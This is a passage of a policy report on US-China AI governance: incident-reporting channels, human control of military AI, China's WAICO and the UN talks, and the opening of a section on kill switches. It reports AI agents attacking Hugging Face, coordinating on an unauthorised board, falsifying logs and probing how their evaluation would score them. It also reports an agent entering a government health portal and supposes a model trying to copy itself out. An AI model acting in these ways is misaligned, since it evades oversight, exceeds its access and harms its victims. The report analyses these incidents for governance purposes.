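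In an essay published during the May summit, CICIR argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and that only China and the United States had the resources to lead the world towards effective governance. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would start with narrow measures, including communication about incidents and joint or parallel exercises. Like LaRoche, she fears that someone will mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

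Nobody in this debate has a good answer to the problem of secrecy. A useful warning might reveal to the country most eager to know how capable an unreleased model is, or which weakness let it escape. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan suggests that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that avoid sensitive details, though distrust could hinder even those.

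### How two real incidents would have tested it

The two best-known incidents of 2026 both involved OpenAI's agents, and neither reached China. They are still a good test of the designs, because it is easy to imagine a Chinese company or ministry as the victim.

Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score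 them.

Suppose the victim had been a Chinese platform. Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders and perhaps evidence that they were running on American servers. For a week after the attack ended, Washington could hardly have given a correct warning, because OpenAI hadn't traced the attack to its agents. Beijing could have used the channel first, to ask whether the Americans knew anything. The Americans could honestly have replied that they didn't know yet and were checking, which would have been little comfort but better than silence.

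By 20 July, Washington could have sent Beijing a useful message saying that agents from an OpenAI test had probably broken into the platform between 11 and 13 July, that no American agency had ordered the break-in, and that OpenAI was containing the agents. The message could also have listed the accounts and addresses the agents had used, so that Chinese engineers could search for further intrusions. This assumes that OpenAI had told Washington the same day, which is why Triolo puts domestic reporting duties first.

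Beijing might not have believed the warning, because a government that had launched the attack would send much the same message. The explanation that the agents were trying to find out how their test was being marked would also have sounded like a poor excuse, even though METR's evidence supports it. The agents had falsified logs, so the company's records would have needed careful checking. METR published its independent findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. Washington could have asked Beijing on the first call to hold off any retaliation, but the proof would have had to follow over several weeks. This is a strong argument for agreeing in advance on what happens after a warning.

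The Medicare incident went unreported for much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that the model had entered non-public parts of the service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

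A warning in this case could have been short, giving the date, the portal, the files opened and the fact that the model had been in training. How soon OpenAI could have sent it depends on when the company noticed the intrusion. European data-protection law requires companies to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Under a similar rule, the Australian government might have heard by 21 June if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion immediately. If OpenAI took two months to notice, the rule would have made little difference, and better monitoring of agents during training would have helped more.

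The two cases would also have fared differently under the proposed thresholds. Both meet Triolo's test of unauthorised access and seem to fall within Sisson's class of accidents during research. Under Chan's test, Hugging Face is debatable and Medicare probably fails, since OpenAI found no sign that anyone's records had been exposed. Yet an incident like Medicare could badly damage relations between rivals. Australia is a close American ally and could be expected to accept that a training exercise had gone wrong. If Chinese investigators had found an American company's agent inside a government health database, and learned that the company had known for weeks, they would probably have called it espionage. A threshold based only on harm would exclude intrusions that look hostile but cause no harm, which are among the cases where a warning is most valuable.

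### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and this competition complicates any cooperation. A country that expects to win or soon draw level has little reason to accept limits on itself.

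At the APEC summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and both he and Xi have rejected a joint slowdown. Chan told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he thought Trump was freer to approve talks because he was confident in America's lead, which fits Bessent's remark that there would be no talks if China were ahead. If so, the dialogue could be at risk as soon as a Chinese laboratory catches up.

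McGuire still sees the talks as a way for each government to understand the risks better and build some confidence. Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology in California, go further and argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before the first AI crisis. An official who has met his counterpart several times knows whom to call and has some sense of when that person is telling the truth, and he would have no time to learn these things during an attack.

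An essay from Tsinghua CISS similarly argues that the Hugging Face attack made sustained communication "even more vital". It also criticizes Beijing for not setting out clear objectives of its own, which it says has let the United States shape much of the proposed agenda. The Chinese summary of the September terms did not list the work on pre-release testing that Bessent described in November, so it is unclear whether Beijing has agreed to discuss such testing.

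Asia Society expects the dialogue to take one to two years to produce a layered arrangement, with technical exchanges under political supervision and a few narrow commitments on risks that both sides recognise. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would be satisfied if the two countries used the first meetings to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

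Even if McGuire is right, most of what the incident channel lacks could be added within the limit he describes. Each country could name a duty officer, agree with the other on standard wording for describing an accident, and require its companies to report within days, all without slowing down or giving up any chips. A practice call about an invented incident, like Xiao's exercises, would be easier still because neither side would have to admit to anything.

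## Human control of nuclear weapons and other military AI

About two weeks before the Washington summit of September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), which contains separate proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both want to stop machines from starting the most dangerous military actions, and Jiang also wants a hotline between the US and Chinese militaries. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

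### The dialogue behind the proposals

Sisson and Jiang take part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The delegations meet in neutral countries, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders. The official talks lapsed after one session, but this dialogue continued, which Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

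The participants have spent much of their time on vocabulary. Each side wrote its own glossary to show the other how it used each term. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) dates the first edition to August 2024 and lists nine terms added in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that the work was also "about understanding why we define things differently".

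Translation is only part of the problem, because writers also use "red lines" to mean different things. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, replying to an earlier proposal by Sisson, called for the two countries to recognise each other's "red lines", meaning subjects too sensitive for cooperation (Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). Jiang uses the phrase for things a machine must never do.

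### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems (NC3). She would apply the same rule to attacks on strategically important infrastructure. A general could still order such an attack and use AI to carry it out. But an autonomous system that was able to start one might do so because it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or came under a hacker's control, and the victim would struggle to tell an accident from an order.

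This makes Sisson's rule easier for Washington to accept. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, May 2026) describes a long-standing American strategy, "left of launch", which aims to disable enemy missiles before anyone fires them, partly through cyberattacks on their command systems. The United States could keep that strategy under Sisson's rule. Jiang also suggests that the two countries explore promises not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3, including by data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or relies on. Such promises would require the United States to give up part of the strategy.

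In September Jiang proposed explicitly prohibiting AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. The first prohibition would restate the 2024 Lima statement as a rule about AI, and the second closely matches Sisson's proposal. Jiang also wants protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care.

Infrastructure is the hardest of these because each country already accuses the other of attacking it. China-US Focus describes American allegations that Chinese hackers have planted malware in transport, power and water systems. Jiang writes that China's Ministry of State Security claimed in October 2025 to have evidence of American attacks on China's national time service since 2022. If these accusations are true, people presumably ordered the operations, so a rule against autonomous attacks would not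 have stopped them. A promise to leave power stations and hospitals alone would go further, but neither government could easily tell whether the other had removed its malware.

Jiang's May paper also proposes a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, beginning with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. The ban would be easy to define, since a submarine either has a crew or doesn't, but an outsider might struggle to find out whether it carries nuclear weapons.

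### What counts as meaningful human control

Jiang wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. China used the term in a 2021 position paper, according to Global Times' *AI’s unbound sprint demands governance with purpose* (2026). The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons instead called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and both phrases are so vague that they could be read to permit almost any weapon.

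People can control a weapon in very different ways. The weapon might wait for an operator to approve each target. It might fire unless a supervisor stops it, which is known as "human on the loop". Or a commander might choose the area, the hours and the type of target in advance and then lose contact with it. All of these involve a person, and in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that policymakers need a careful classification of them before they can write useful rules.

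Human supervision is probably weaker than it sounds. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that it collapses in realistic operations because machines act faster than people can think, and because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own doubts. The supervisor ends up "rubber-stamping" the machine's decisions. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) suggests that the US and China could begin their dialogue with this problem, since both worry about it.

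Having a person approve each decision is not enough either if that person has no basis for refusing. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a basis in September 1983, when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged the warning false because a real first strike would have used many more, and ground radar did not confirm it. A definition of human control that captured what Petrov did would have to specify how long the person has to decide and what he can check the machine's output against. Militaries may resist that much detail, since knowing how many seconds an air-defence crew has to decide would help anyone planning to attack it.

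### How two defensive systems could start a crisis

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start a war or make one worse are still lacking. One possible scenario is Jiang's main worry, that one country's defensive AI will respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country will mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understands what happened. The details and times below are invented.

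| Time | Event | Proposal that might interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An American AI agent exceeds its instructions and probes a Chinese military network | None, unless the network is part of NC3 |
| 4 seconds | A Chinese defensive system disables the server behind the probe, which also relays American missile warnings | Only humans may start attacks on NC3 |
| 9 seconds | An American defensive system retaliates by cutting power to the Chinese network and the city around it | Protection for energy systems |
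| 2 minutes | Duty officers in both countries see the alarms | Military hotline |
| 20 minutes | Ministers discuss retaliation, each believing that the other side struck first | Military hotline |
| 30 minutes | A warning system, now missing much of its data, recommends a nuclear launch | No AI decision to use nuclear weapons |

A hotline would be far too slow to stop the machines. If they kept responding to each other every five seconds, they would make 24 moves before the duty officers saw an alarm, and 240 before the ministers met. Until then, only software could interrupt the exchange, so engineers would have to build in Sisson's rule in advance, making the system stop for a person's approval before striking certain targets. That pause would put the defender at a military disadvantage, because a real attacker would not wait for the decision. One compromise would be to let defensive systems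 block traffic on their own networks immediately, but require a person's approval for any action that reaches into someone else's network.

Stopping at the right targets also requires recognising them. Jiang notes that NC3 may be widely distributed and include many civilian and dual-use systems, like the American server in this example. He wants the two sides to explore how to tell such systems apart. Exchanging lists of systems to avoid would be the obvious method, but it would also show a hostile planner what to hit.

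The shared definition matters at the 4-second and 9-second steps. If an officer approved the defensive software six months earlier, both governments could claim that a person had authorised everything it did. Agreeing in advance that such approval does not count would close the loophole.

Even if the ban on nuclear decisions by AI holds, a president could still order a launch based on false information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers have fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglected more realistic threats. It discusses a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Jiang cites the same result as a reason for concern. The simulations are weak evidence about the systems that militaries would actually install, but they are a good reason not to ask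 a chatbot for advice during a nuclear crisis.

### Whether anyone would answer the hotline

The two militaries already have a crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to answer American officials' calls in February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying. Experts including Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University have questioned the line's usefulness for that reason. Freeman wrote in January 2026 that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

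Supporters of hotlines assume that a government responsible for an accident will be eager to explain itself. The 2023 balloon incident is only a single case, but it counts against that assumption, because China had the balloon to explain and did not take the US call.

The American calls in 2023 failed because of a decision in Beijing, a problem that better equipment would not solve. Jiang recommends new hotlines such as CATALINK, a communications system that Kelly and colleagues' institute is developing to withstand a crisis. It could be valuable if a cyberattack brought down ordinary networks.

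A more useful change would be to give the person answering less to decide. The Straits Times describes Jiang's hotline as a way to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two presidents could approve those messages in advance and let a duty officer choose between them. "Still under investigation" commits a government to very little, and it might be enough to delay retaliation at minute 20 of the invented crisis. Freeman describes junior Chinese officers as having little power to take the initiative, which suggests that Beijing would be uncomfortable giving a duty officer even this choice.

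The civilian incident channel under discussion since September could carry the same message, but the message would probably reach Bessent and He Lifeng first, and neither commands military forces.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The closest to an official answer came from the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted this among the major achievements of the president's trip. However, VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. For the Lima meeting, by contrast, the White House published the exact sentence.

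The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement but weaker. Lima required human "control" over a single decision, while Bessent's account covers military decisions in general but requires only that people be "involved". An officer who glances at a machine's list of targets before passing it on would count as involved. The Chinese government's summary of the September summit had been more general still, affirming that "AI must be kept under human control" without mentioning weapons (Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

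Reports also differ about which decisions the understanding covers. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says it covers only "major" ones and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Taken literally, VOA's "always" would rule out shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since a crew may have no time to approve each shot. No navy is likely to give those up, so "major" is probably closer to what the two leaders had in mind.

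But it leaves unclear what counts as major. A bombing raid and a commander's order to release 200 drones are clearly major, but each drone's choice of target might not be. Disabling a single radar could seem minor to the attacker but look to the victim like the start of a nuclear war. Sisson and Jiang avoid some of this problem by listing protected targets, so their rule depends on what an attack hits rather than on how large anyone thinks it is.

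### What the two militaries are building

According to Liao, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries. He supports the Shenzhen understanding but warns that, without defined limits on AI, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

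The Pentagon is moving in the same direction. Global Times lists a January 2026 strategy for "AI acceleration", a Defense Department platform that reportedly runs more than 100,000 AI agents, and agreements in May with eight technology companies to deploy advanced AI on classified networks. It also claims that the strategy weakens earlier commitments to responsible AI. Global Times is a state-run newspaper accusing a rival, but *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, supports the general picture and describes a growing use of AI in American military decisions.

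Beijing is more willing than Washington to state the principle of human control. In March 2026 its defence ministry was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and replied that people must control all relevant weapon systems (China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026)). China's delegation made the same point at an international summit on military AI, but neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration (Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*).

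Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, even as they agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agree on keeping nuclear command "strictly outside the ambit of AI". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "unrealistic", which seems closer to what the two militaries are doing. AI is attractive because it can help commanders notice an attack sooner and keep their networks running.

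The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts see AI in American nuclear command as a threat to China's second strike (its ability to retaliate after an attack). They expect China to respond with nuclear forces that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences. A pledge that humans will make launch decisions does not ease this fear, because an American president with better information could still decide to strike first.

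### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth having

Some people doubt that anyone could check such promises. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Sheena Greitens asked the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz whether the promises might be merely "temporary and tactical", because the use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether an officer or a program made a decision. Even if a government let foreigners read its nuclear software, which none would, it could change the code after they left. Jiang concedes that his measures "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances".

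This matters less for nuclear launch, because the Lima pledge asked neither government to give up anything it wanted. Jiang describes its aim as securing the national leadership's "absolute control" of nuclear weapons against unauthorised decisions by other people as well as machines. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022 without waiting for China. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) cites that earlier commitment to explain why the subject never appealed to Beijing as a bargaining point. The commitment is also good evidence that Washington considered the rule worth keeping for its own sake.

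Self-interest is much less likely to keep humans in control of cyber defence. A country whose software waits for a human decision could lose to a faster opponent, so each country would be tempted to remove the delay, most of all in a crisis. The sceptics' doubts are therefore largely justified for Sisson's rule, but mostly not for nuclear launch.

Jiang mentions that some Chinese experts see a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as one way to reduce the temptation. They believe it would ease the time pressure on NC3, since a country that only intends to retaliate can afford to wait, provided its weapons would survive. This argument suits China, which already has such a policy, because only the United States would have to change. The point about time is still sound, since the few minutes Petrov had to judge the warning would have been far less dangerous if Soviet leaders had been willing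 to wait for the missiles to land before responding.

Lonergan would judge these efforts not as arms control but as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. By that standard, a pledge need not be verifiable, but the other side should learn something from it. Chinese planners learn almost nothing from the Shenzhen understanding about how American warning software works. They would learn more if the two governments compared what each means by human control and how each maintains it, as Jiang suggests.

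Experts in the two countries disagree about how soon to hold detailed talks on military AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants to move talks about AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Sun advises against rushing into substantive military dialogues and would first persuade other nuclear powers to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Britain and France have already committed to it, so Russia would be the important addition. Jiang also considers nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he thinks may run a greater risk of losing control. He suggests that China approach Pakistan and the United States approach India.

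## China's proposed global AI organisation and the United Nations talks

Talks between Washington and Beijing leave out the other 191 UN member states, although a serious AI accident could harm any of them. China has offered those countries another forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the UN has started a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The United States has not joined WAICO, and Trump opposes international regulation of AI.

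### How WAICO came about

Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles: countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and they should develop it as a global public good under the UN.

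China turned these principles into a programme at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The conference issued a plan, which Xinhua published in full as *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan again presented AI as a possible "international public good". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that Premier Li Qiang also proposed WAICO there and warned delegates, many from developing countries, about an AI "monopoly".

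Twenty-nine governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Eight more joined within weeks. SESEC lists 16 Asian members (counting Russia), 13 African, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three European (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that these 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's land and population. But The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country signed, and India and South Korea are also missing from SESEC's list. China is the only member whose companies compete near the frontier of AI.

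It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify, according to Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and names no third country, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two. The members have already held a first summit in Beijing.

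### What WAICO may decide

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines WAICO's founding agreement article by article. The organisation's purposes include wider access to AI, international cooperation and a collective response to the technology's risks. It may match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, train people, encourage open-source development, and align its members' strategies, rules and technical standards. Its work is limited to civilian AI. None of the functions he lists would let WAICO inspect a data centre or order a company to stop training a model.

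A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of the whole membership attends. Once all 38 countries have ratified, a meeting would need at least 26 of them. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would carry a decision.

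Magliveras worries about WAICO's early months, when it might have only three members and two of them could meet and decide everything. He says a single vote would be enough to pass a decision, but this is true only if the other country at the meeting abstains. Rules made by two or three governments would have little claim to represent the world, and countries that ratified later would have to accept them or try to change them.

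WAICO's members pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may adjust the amounts for members' wealth. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and accept donations from companies and individuals, provided that the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. That condition will matter if Chinese AI companies become large donors, since they would also be obvious suppliers for the matching service.

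Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. A member that disliked them could still leave by giving a year's notice.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's two bodies come from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly approved in September 2024. The Assembly settled their terms on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to supply expert assessments, and governments meet at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss what to do. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limited both bodies to the "non-military domain", so neither was to deal with the subjects that Sisson and Jiang care about most.

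The Dialogue held an opening event in New York in September 2025 and began its first full session in Geneva on 6 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. The UN invited all 193 member states. Guterres asked for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to programmers accepting AI-written software without reading it. Brookings (2026) discusses the session alongside that summer's G7 summit in Évian, France, where the heads of frontier AI companies sat at the leaders' table, and interprets this series of meetings as showing a widening divide between the United States and China.

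According to Magliveras, none of the UN's initiatives can lead to binding rules on AI, and nobody there is discussing a treaty. He harshly criticises the UN for this, because he believes that only global regulation will work and that the UN should have provided it. He also believes that its failure has left an opening for newcomers such as WAICO.

The panel could still be useful without power to make rules. One obstacle in Geneva in 2024 was that Chinese delegates found American fears about loss of control too abstract to negotiate over. An assessment by scientists whom both governments trusted might narrow that disagreement. A Chinese official would also find it easier to cite a UN panel than Anthropic or the US Commerce Department.

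The UN Security Council is the one body that could do more than advise, since its resolutions can bind every member state. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired its high-level debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Guterres and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi briefed the members. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that the members shared concerns about military misuse and digital inequality, but disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubted that an institution whose permanent membership dates from 1945 could keep up with the technology.

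Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on AI's risks on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. That week, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue and an incident channel, both limited to the two governments.

### Beijing's case for a global forum

China argues that because AI will shape every country's future, every country should have a say in its rules and a fair chance to use it. At the 2025 Security Council debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for an urgent international consensus to ensure that AI is for "good and for all" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). In Shanghai, Guterres similarly said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first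 global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

In his speech at the 2026 conference, Xi urged governments to be more alert to risk and to keep AI under human control. But he opposed stretching national security to cover AI, or putting one country's security above everyone else's, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). These objections were clearly aimed at American export controls. On this view, a safety rule is legitimate if it protects everyone, but not if it keeps the technology in the hands of those who already have it.

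China is offering poorer countries practical help. Xi promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and cooperation through regional bodies such as the African Union. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo of Tsinghua CISS says the offer also includes open-source models and infrastructure, and that developed countries may take part too. A health ministry in Zambia, a founding member, could in principle find a free model, a computer supplier and a course for its engineers in one place. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, thinks this access is what attracts members. It adds that China may look like the steadier partner because American rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models have changed so quickly.

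This offer conflicts with some of the safety measures under discussion. CEIAS observes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. That is reasonable for most uses of AI, such as reading X-rays, where wide availability does no harm. But publishing the weights of a model that can break into banks would also give it to the criminals and terrorists Bessent wants to keep from getting such models. WAICO's founding aims do not include a rule about which models are too dangerous to publish, and its open-source ecosystem would need one.

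WAICO also complicates Beijing's attachment to the UN. It is independent of the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, and has its headquarters in China. The agreement calls for convergence with the UN's work, and its supporters can fairly say that the UN was moving slowly. But WAICO also gives China a second way to influence the UN, because 38 countries that have already agreed on a position in Shanghai could bring it to the Global Dialogue together.

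### Washington's case for staying out

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the Shenzhen summit (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). After Trump's remarks at the summit, acceptance looked very unlikely. He called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people have to watch, and vowed not to allow rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology" (VOA). If losing that potential is the main danger, an international regulator could do more harm than the accidents it prevents.

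The voting rules give Washington another reason not to join. The United States would be the 39th member, with one vote. If every member voted, it would need 13 other members to help it block a proposal, and the organisation includes Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus but few close American partners. In a bilateral negotiation, the United States can block any proposal on its own.

Iran's conduct at the first summit would not have reassured American officials. Its delegates proposed a department for AI ethics. But one of them also condemned "unilateral coercive measures" and, despite WAICO's civilian mandate, accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a war in which 168 pupils at an Iranian school died, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

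The strongest American worry is that WAICO could spread Chinese standards even without any authority. If engineers from 30 countries trained on Chinese models, and their ministries then adopted the tests and technical formats used in that training, any company selling to those ministries would have to meet the same requirements, even if no treaty required it. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be pluralism or the adoption of Chinese standards in practice.

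But staying out does nothing to prevent this. If Washington objects to WAICO's standards, it needs something to offer the same health ministry. UA.News names Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips from China, as WAICO's rival. That may suit countries that make chips, but it is of little use to a country that only wants a working model and people who can run it.

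The US and Chinese governments are closer on limits to AI development than they sound in their speeches. Both have rejected a joint slowdown, and neither has asked for an international body that could halt development at one of its own companies.

### What either route could do about a dangerous training run

Suppose a company is three weeks into a planned 87-day training run when its engineers discover that the model has tried to copy itself to outside servers. They tell their government, but the company wants to continue the run.

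If the company is American, WAICO has no authority over it. The Council could publish an appeal, but Washington would probably dismiss it as a rival's complaint. If the company is Chinese, the Council could put the matter to a vote, but 18 countries would have to vote against the organisation's founder and host. Even if they did, WAICO would have no inspectors to send. A run by either country's military would fall outside WAICO's mandate.

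The UN's scientific panel could study the incident and explain how serious it was if someone gave it the data. Its findings would help more with the next case than with this one, because the training would be over in nine weeks. The Security Council can meet within hours and could order the run to stop, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could act only if the government responsible allowed it to.

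Bessent and He Lifeng could talk the same day. Neither government has promised to halt a training run at the other's request, and the incident channel would not oblige it to. But the official receiving the call would represent the government whose police, courts and regulators have power over the company responsible. The caller would have to persuade him, but would not need to win a vote. The risk is that the official would take the warning as a sign that his country was about to win, or that the caller would tell his own country's laboratories to hurry.

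For a training run inside either country, the bilateral route is clearly better, though weak. This changes if the company rents its computers in Malaysia, a WAICO member. Washington and Beijing could put pressure on the company, but only the Malaysian government could send someone into the data centre. If the two powers ever agreed on a limit, they would need countries like Malaysia to adopt it too, or developers could move there.

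The United States and the Soviet Union worked out the main terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, then put them to other countries, which demanded changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. WAICO and the Global Dialogue could similarly let other countries consider a draft AI agreement and seek changes, but Washington and Beijing would first need to produce the draft.

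## Kill switches for AI models

### What Trump has said

In an interview broadcast by Fox Business on 15 April 2026, Trump seemed to endorse a kill switch for AI. Maria Bartiromo had asked whether AI could undermine confidence in the banks. She then asked two questions at once, whether government should have some safeguards and whether there should be "a kill switch for some of these AI agents". Trump answered, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI." Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026), contains the full exchange.

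Trump may only have been agreeing to safeguards in general. Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026) merged the two questions into one, and other outlets read much more into his answer. Financial Express (2026) wrote that he had warned of a threat to humanity's existence, but the transcript contains no such warning. The newspaper correctly noted that he had not explained how a switch would work, who would control it or what would justify using it. He also did not say whether it would apply to Chinese models, or to models that a company was still testing.

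By September Trump sounded as if the problem were solved. He said people would "always have something to stop them" and described "a little gear" for halting a robot he didn't like. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), which quotes the remark, points out that no red button for AI exists. Days later he dismissed experts' warnings as a "sick conspiracy", according to Hill's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026). Lidovky.cz's Czech-language report *Jsem dostatečná pojistka proti nevyzpytatelné umělé inteligenci, prohlásil Trump* says he also wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president.

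### What someone can switch off

A company that serves a large model runs thousands of sessions at once. Each session is one conversation or task, with its own record of what the model has read and done, but all of them use the same weights. Anyone who wants to stop the model therefore has to decide whether to stop one session, some of them, or all of them.

| What stops | Who can stop it | What keeps running |
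|---|---|---|
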